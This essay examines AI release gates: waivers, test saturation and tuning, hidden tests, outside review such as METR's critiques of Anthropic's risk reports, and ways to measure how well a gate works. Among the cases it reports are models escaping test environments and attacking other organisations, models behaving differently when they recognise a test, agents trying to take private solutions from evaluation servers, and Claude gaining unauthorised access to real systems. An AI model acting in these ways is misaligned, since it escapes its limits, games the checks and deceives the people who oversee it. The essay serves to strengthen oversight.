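The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

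Pressure can also discourage people from objecting. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it had, but OpenAI says the team remains. It's hard to settle either dispute from public information, but a gate weakens even if employees only believe they could lose their jobs for objecting.

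A company under pressure needs an honest way to release something that hasn't met a requirement. Otherwise staff may rerun a noisy test until it passes, or quietly lower a threshold. A waiver records permission to release anyway. It should name an owner, give a reason, list compensating measures and set an expiry date. For the email assistant, one might read:

> "No fluent speaker has red-teamed the assistant in Portuguese, because our tester is ill until 10 February. Portuguese-speaking customers wait six days for a reply. Until the exercise is complete, an employee who reads Portuguese will approve every reply, and the assistant can't promise refunds. The head of customer service owns this waiver. It expires on 1 March, when the software will return Portuguese emails to drafting."

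The reason for launching without a test should explain what would be lost by waiting. "The launch is on Tuesday" is not enough without an explanation of why Thursday would be worse. The compensating measures should reduce the same risk that the missing test was meant to detect. If that test was for hidden instructions in Portuguese, for instance, watching the error log more closely does little to reduce the risk.

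Software should enforce the expiry date, since the people who wanted the release have little reason to remember it. A more senior person should decide whether to grant a second extension, because by then the company is close to abandoning the requirement. Nobody should be able to waive a failed veto check. For example, if the assistant sent one customer's invoice to another customer during testing, the company should fix the assistant or keep it in drafting mode.

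A company can also avoid needing waivers by rewriting its rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Rules for a fast-changing technology need to change, but a new rule doesn't expire as a waiver does. A company should therefore review rule changes at least as carefully as waivers, and preferably when no release is waiting.

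### How tests lose their value

Even a gate without waivers becomes weaker if its tests stay the same. One reason is saturation, when nearly every version passes. If every recent version of the email assistant passes the same 85 of 100 tasks, only the other 15 can show which version is better. Saturation is fine in a regression suite.

Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer uses them to show what a model can't do. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it had too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned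 in another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Teams also tune their systems to the tests, often without meaning to. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the assistant's prompt on the same 100 tasks. Each version has a true success rate of 90%, so their scores differ only by chance. The best of the 20 will score about 95% on average, and the engineers will choose it. Its expected score on 100 new tasks is still 90%, so the gate overstates the assistant's reliability by about five percentage points.

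Finally, people may start to use a system differently. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. This made flattery a more serious fault, because a flattering answer about stopping medication could be dangerous, while one about a poem does little harm. The release gate still had no test for flattery.

The usual defence against tuning is a test that the system's builders can't see. For the email assistant, somebody outside the product team could keep 100 tasks secret and tell the team only whether a release passed. If the assistant scores 96% on the visible tasks and 84% on equally difficult hidden ones, the team has probably tuned it to the visible set.

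Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If the team submits 20 versions and keeps the one that passes, it is tuning to the hidden test without reading it. The company should limit the number of attempts per release and replace some of the test's tasks every few months.

As saturated tasks move into the regression suite, the company should replace them with harder ones that the current version sometimes fails. It should keep any test for a severe harm, even if the assistant has been passing it for a long time.

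New tasks can also come from incidents. OpenAI found that when its long-running model's results improved on tests based on incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past episodes with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures, and replaying known failures doesn't test how the safeguards would handle new ones.

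### How far to trust a pass

Recent models can behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026) warned in March that this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Agents have also interfered with grading. For example, OpenAI reported in July that agents had tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from an evaluation's servers.

A simple calculation shows how much this can reduce the value of a pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe in some particular way. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is:

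(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and, when it does, passes as often as a safe one. It then passes 57.5% of the time overall, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to only about 6%. If an unsafe model always recognises the test, a pass leaves that chance at 10%.

The developer should therefore give more weight to how a model behaves in ordinary use. METR agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have this evidence before the first release, which is another reason to start with few users and limited powers.

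Interference with grading is easier to prevent. The company can keep the answers and the grading software where the agent's account can't access them. It should also read the logs of failed runs and some passing ones, starting with any that scored surprisingly well.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer trusts its own evidence too much. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend.

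Anthropic supported the rating by arguing that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. It also expected its safeguards to prevent many of the possible catastrophes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that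 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If the risk is low mainly because of what the models can't do, a more capable model could raise it even if nothing else gets worse. In June, METR had already struggled to establish what one of these models couldn't do.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes. The review appeared about three months after the period it covered, too late to affect the release of those models.

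METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers couldn't check much of the related evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster.

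Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei has promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which should give them better information. But the last objection is the most serious for a release gate, because access alone doesn't let an evaluator stop a release.

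Outside review has nevertheless helped uncover an incident that Anthropic missed. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them before METR had read them.

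### Measuring the gate itself

A company can also measure how well its own gate works:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Releases blocked or changed** | Releases that reviewers held, rejected or altered / all releases | A low share can mean good releases or a weak gate |
| **Catch rate** | Faults found at the gate / all known faults that were present at the gate | New releases look best, because nobody has had time to find the rest |
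| **Age of open findings** | Days since testers reported each unrepaired fault, grouped by severity | Staff can lower it by closing findings without a retest |
| **Waivers past expiry** | Waivers still in use after their end date | Routine extensions keep it at zero |
| **Detection of faulty builds** | Deliberately faulty builds rejected / all those submitted | Obvious faults make it look too good |

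The share of blocked releases is the easiest measure to collect, but it is hard to interpret on its own. The company should look at a low share, such as zero holds in Maiorano's 38 runs, alongside the catch rate. If reviewers block nothing and few faults turn up later, the releases may have had few faults to catch.

Suppose the email assistant's gate found 3 faults before release, and customers and staff found 6 more over the next three months. If all 6 were already present at the gate, its catch rate was at most 3 of 9, or one third. Any faults that nobody has found would lower the rate. If there were 3 of these, it would be 3 of 12, or one quarter.

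The company can estimate how many faults remain by having two teams test the same version separately. Suppose one team finds 10 faults and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it probably finds about 40% of faults, which implies a total of about 8 / 0.4 = 20. The teams have found 14 different faults, leaving about 6. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy-to-find faults.

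A catch rate from nine faults is imprecise, so the company should combine the faults from several releases before it draws conclusions. It should compare releases after the same length of time, such as 90 days. It should also report severe faults separately, because a gate that catches nine spelling mistakes and misses one leaked invoice still has a catch rate of 90%.

The age of open findings covers only faults that somebody has noticed, so the company should also record how long each escaped fault existed before anyone found it. An internal setting at Anthropic left contractors without bioweapon filters and went unnoticed for about eleven months, which suggests a problem with monitoring as well as with the original review.

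Deliberately faulty builds give quicker results because the company doesn't have to wait for customers to find problems. An engineer could prepare 20 versions of the assistant, each with a different fault, such as a missing refund cap or a prompt that tells it to agree with whatever the customer says. The people who run the gate shouldn't know which versions are faulty, and the software should make it impossible to release the faulty ones.

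If the gate rejects 14 of the 20 faulty builds, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. The six misses are more useful than the percentage, since each one points to a missing or badly designed test. OpenAI might have learned in advance that it had no test for sycophancy if it had run a deliberately sycophantic build through its gate. The exercise should also include some harmless changes, because a gate that rejects everything would have a 100% detection rate.

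### Which remedies have evidence

The best evidence is for limited release, close monitoring and new tests based on incidents. OpenAI used all three with its long-running model and reports safer behaviour afterwards. But this is one company's account of one model. OpenAI also retrained the model at the same time, so the effect of each remedy is unclear. There is also some direct evidence for outside review, which led Anthropic to an incident its own search had missed.

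Maiorano's experiments with damaged prompts show that testing deliberately faulty builds is practical. It is unknown whether companies that regularly do this release fewer harmful systems. The case for hidden tests is partly mathematical, because picking the best-scoring of many versions inflates its score even if nobody intends it. That reasoning does not show how much hidden tests improve real release decisions.

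Expiry dates on waivers, tracking the age of findings, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and letting testers' unease block a launch have not yet been shown to affect AI releases. GPT-4o is a strong example in favour of letting unease block a launch, but people chose it because they already knew the outcome. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by recording its testers' doubts before every launch and publishing how often those doubts turned out to be right.
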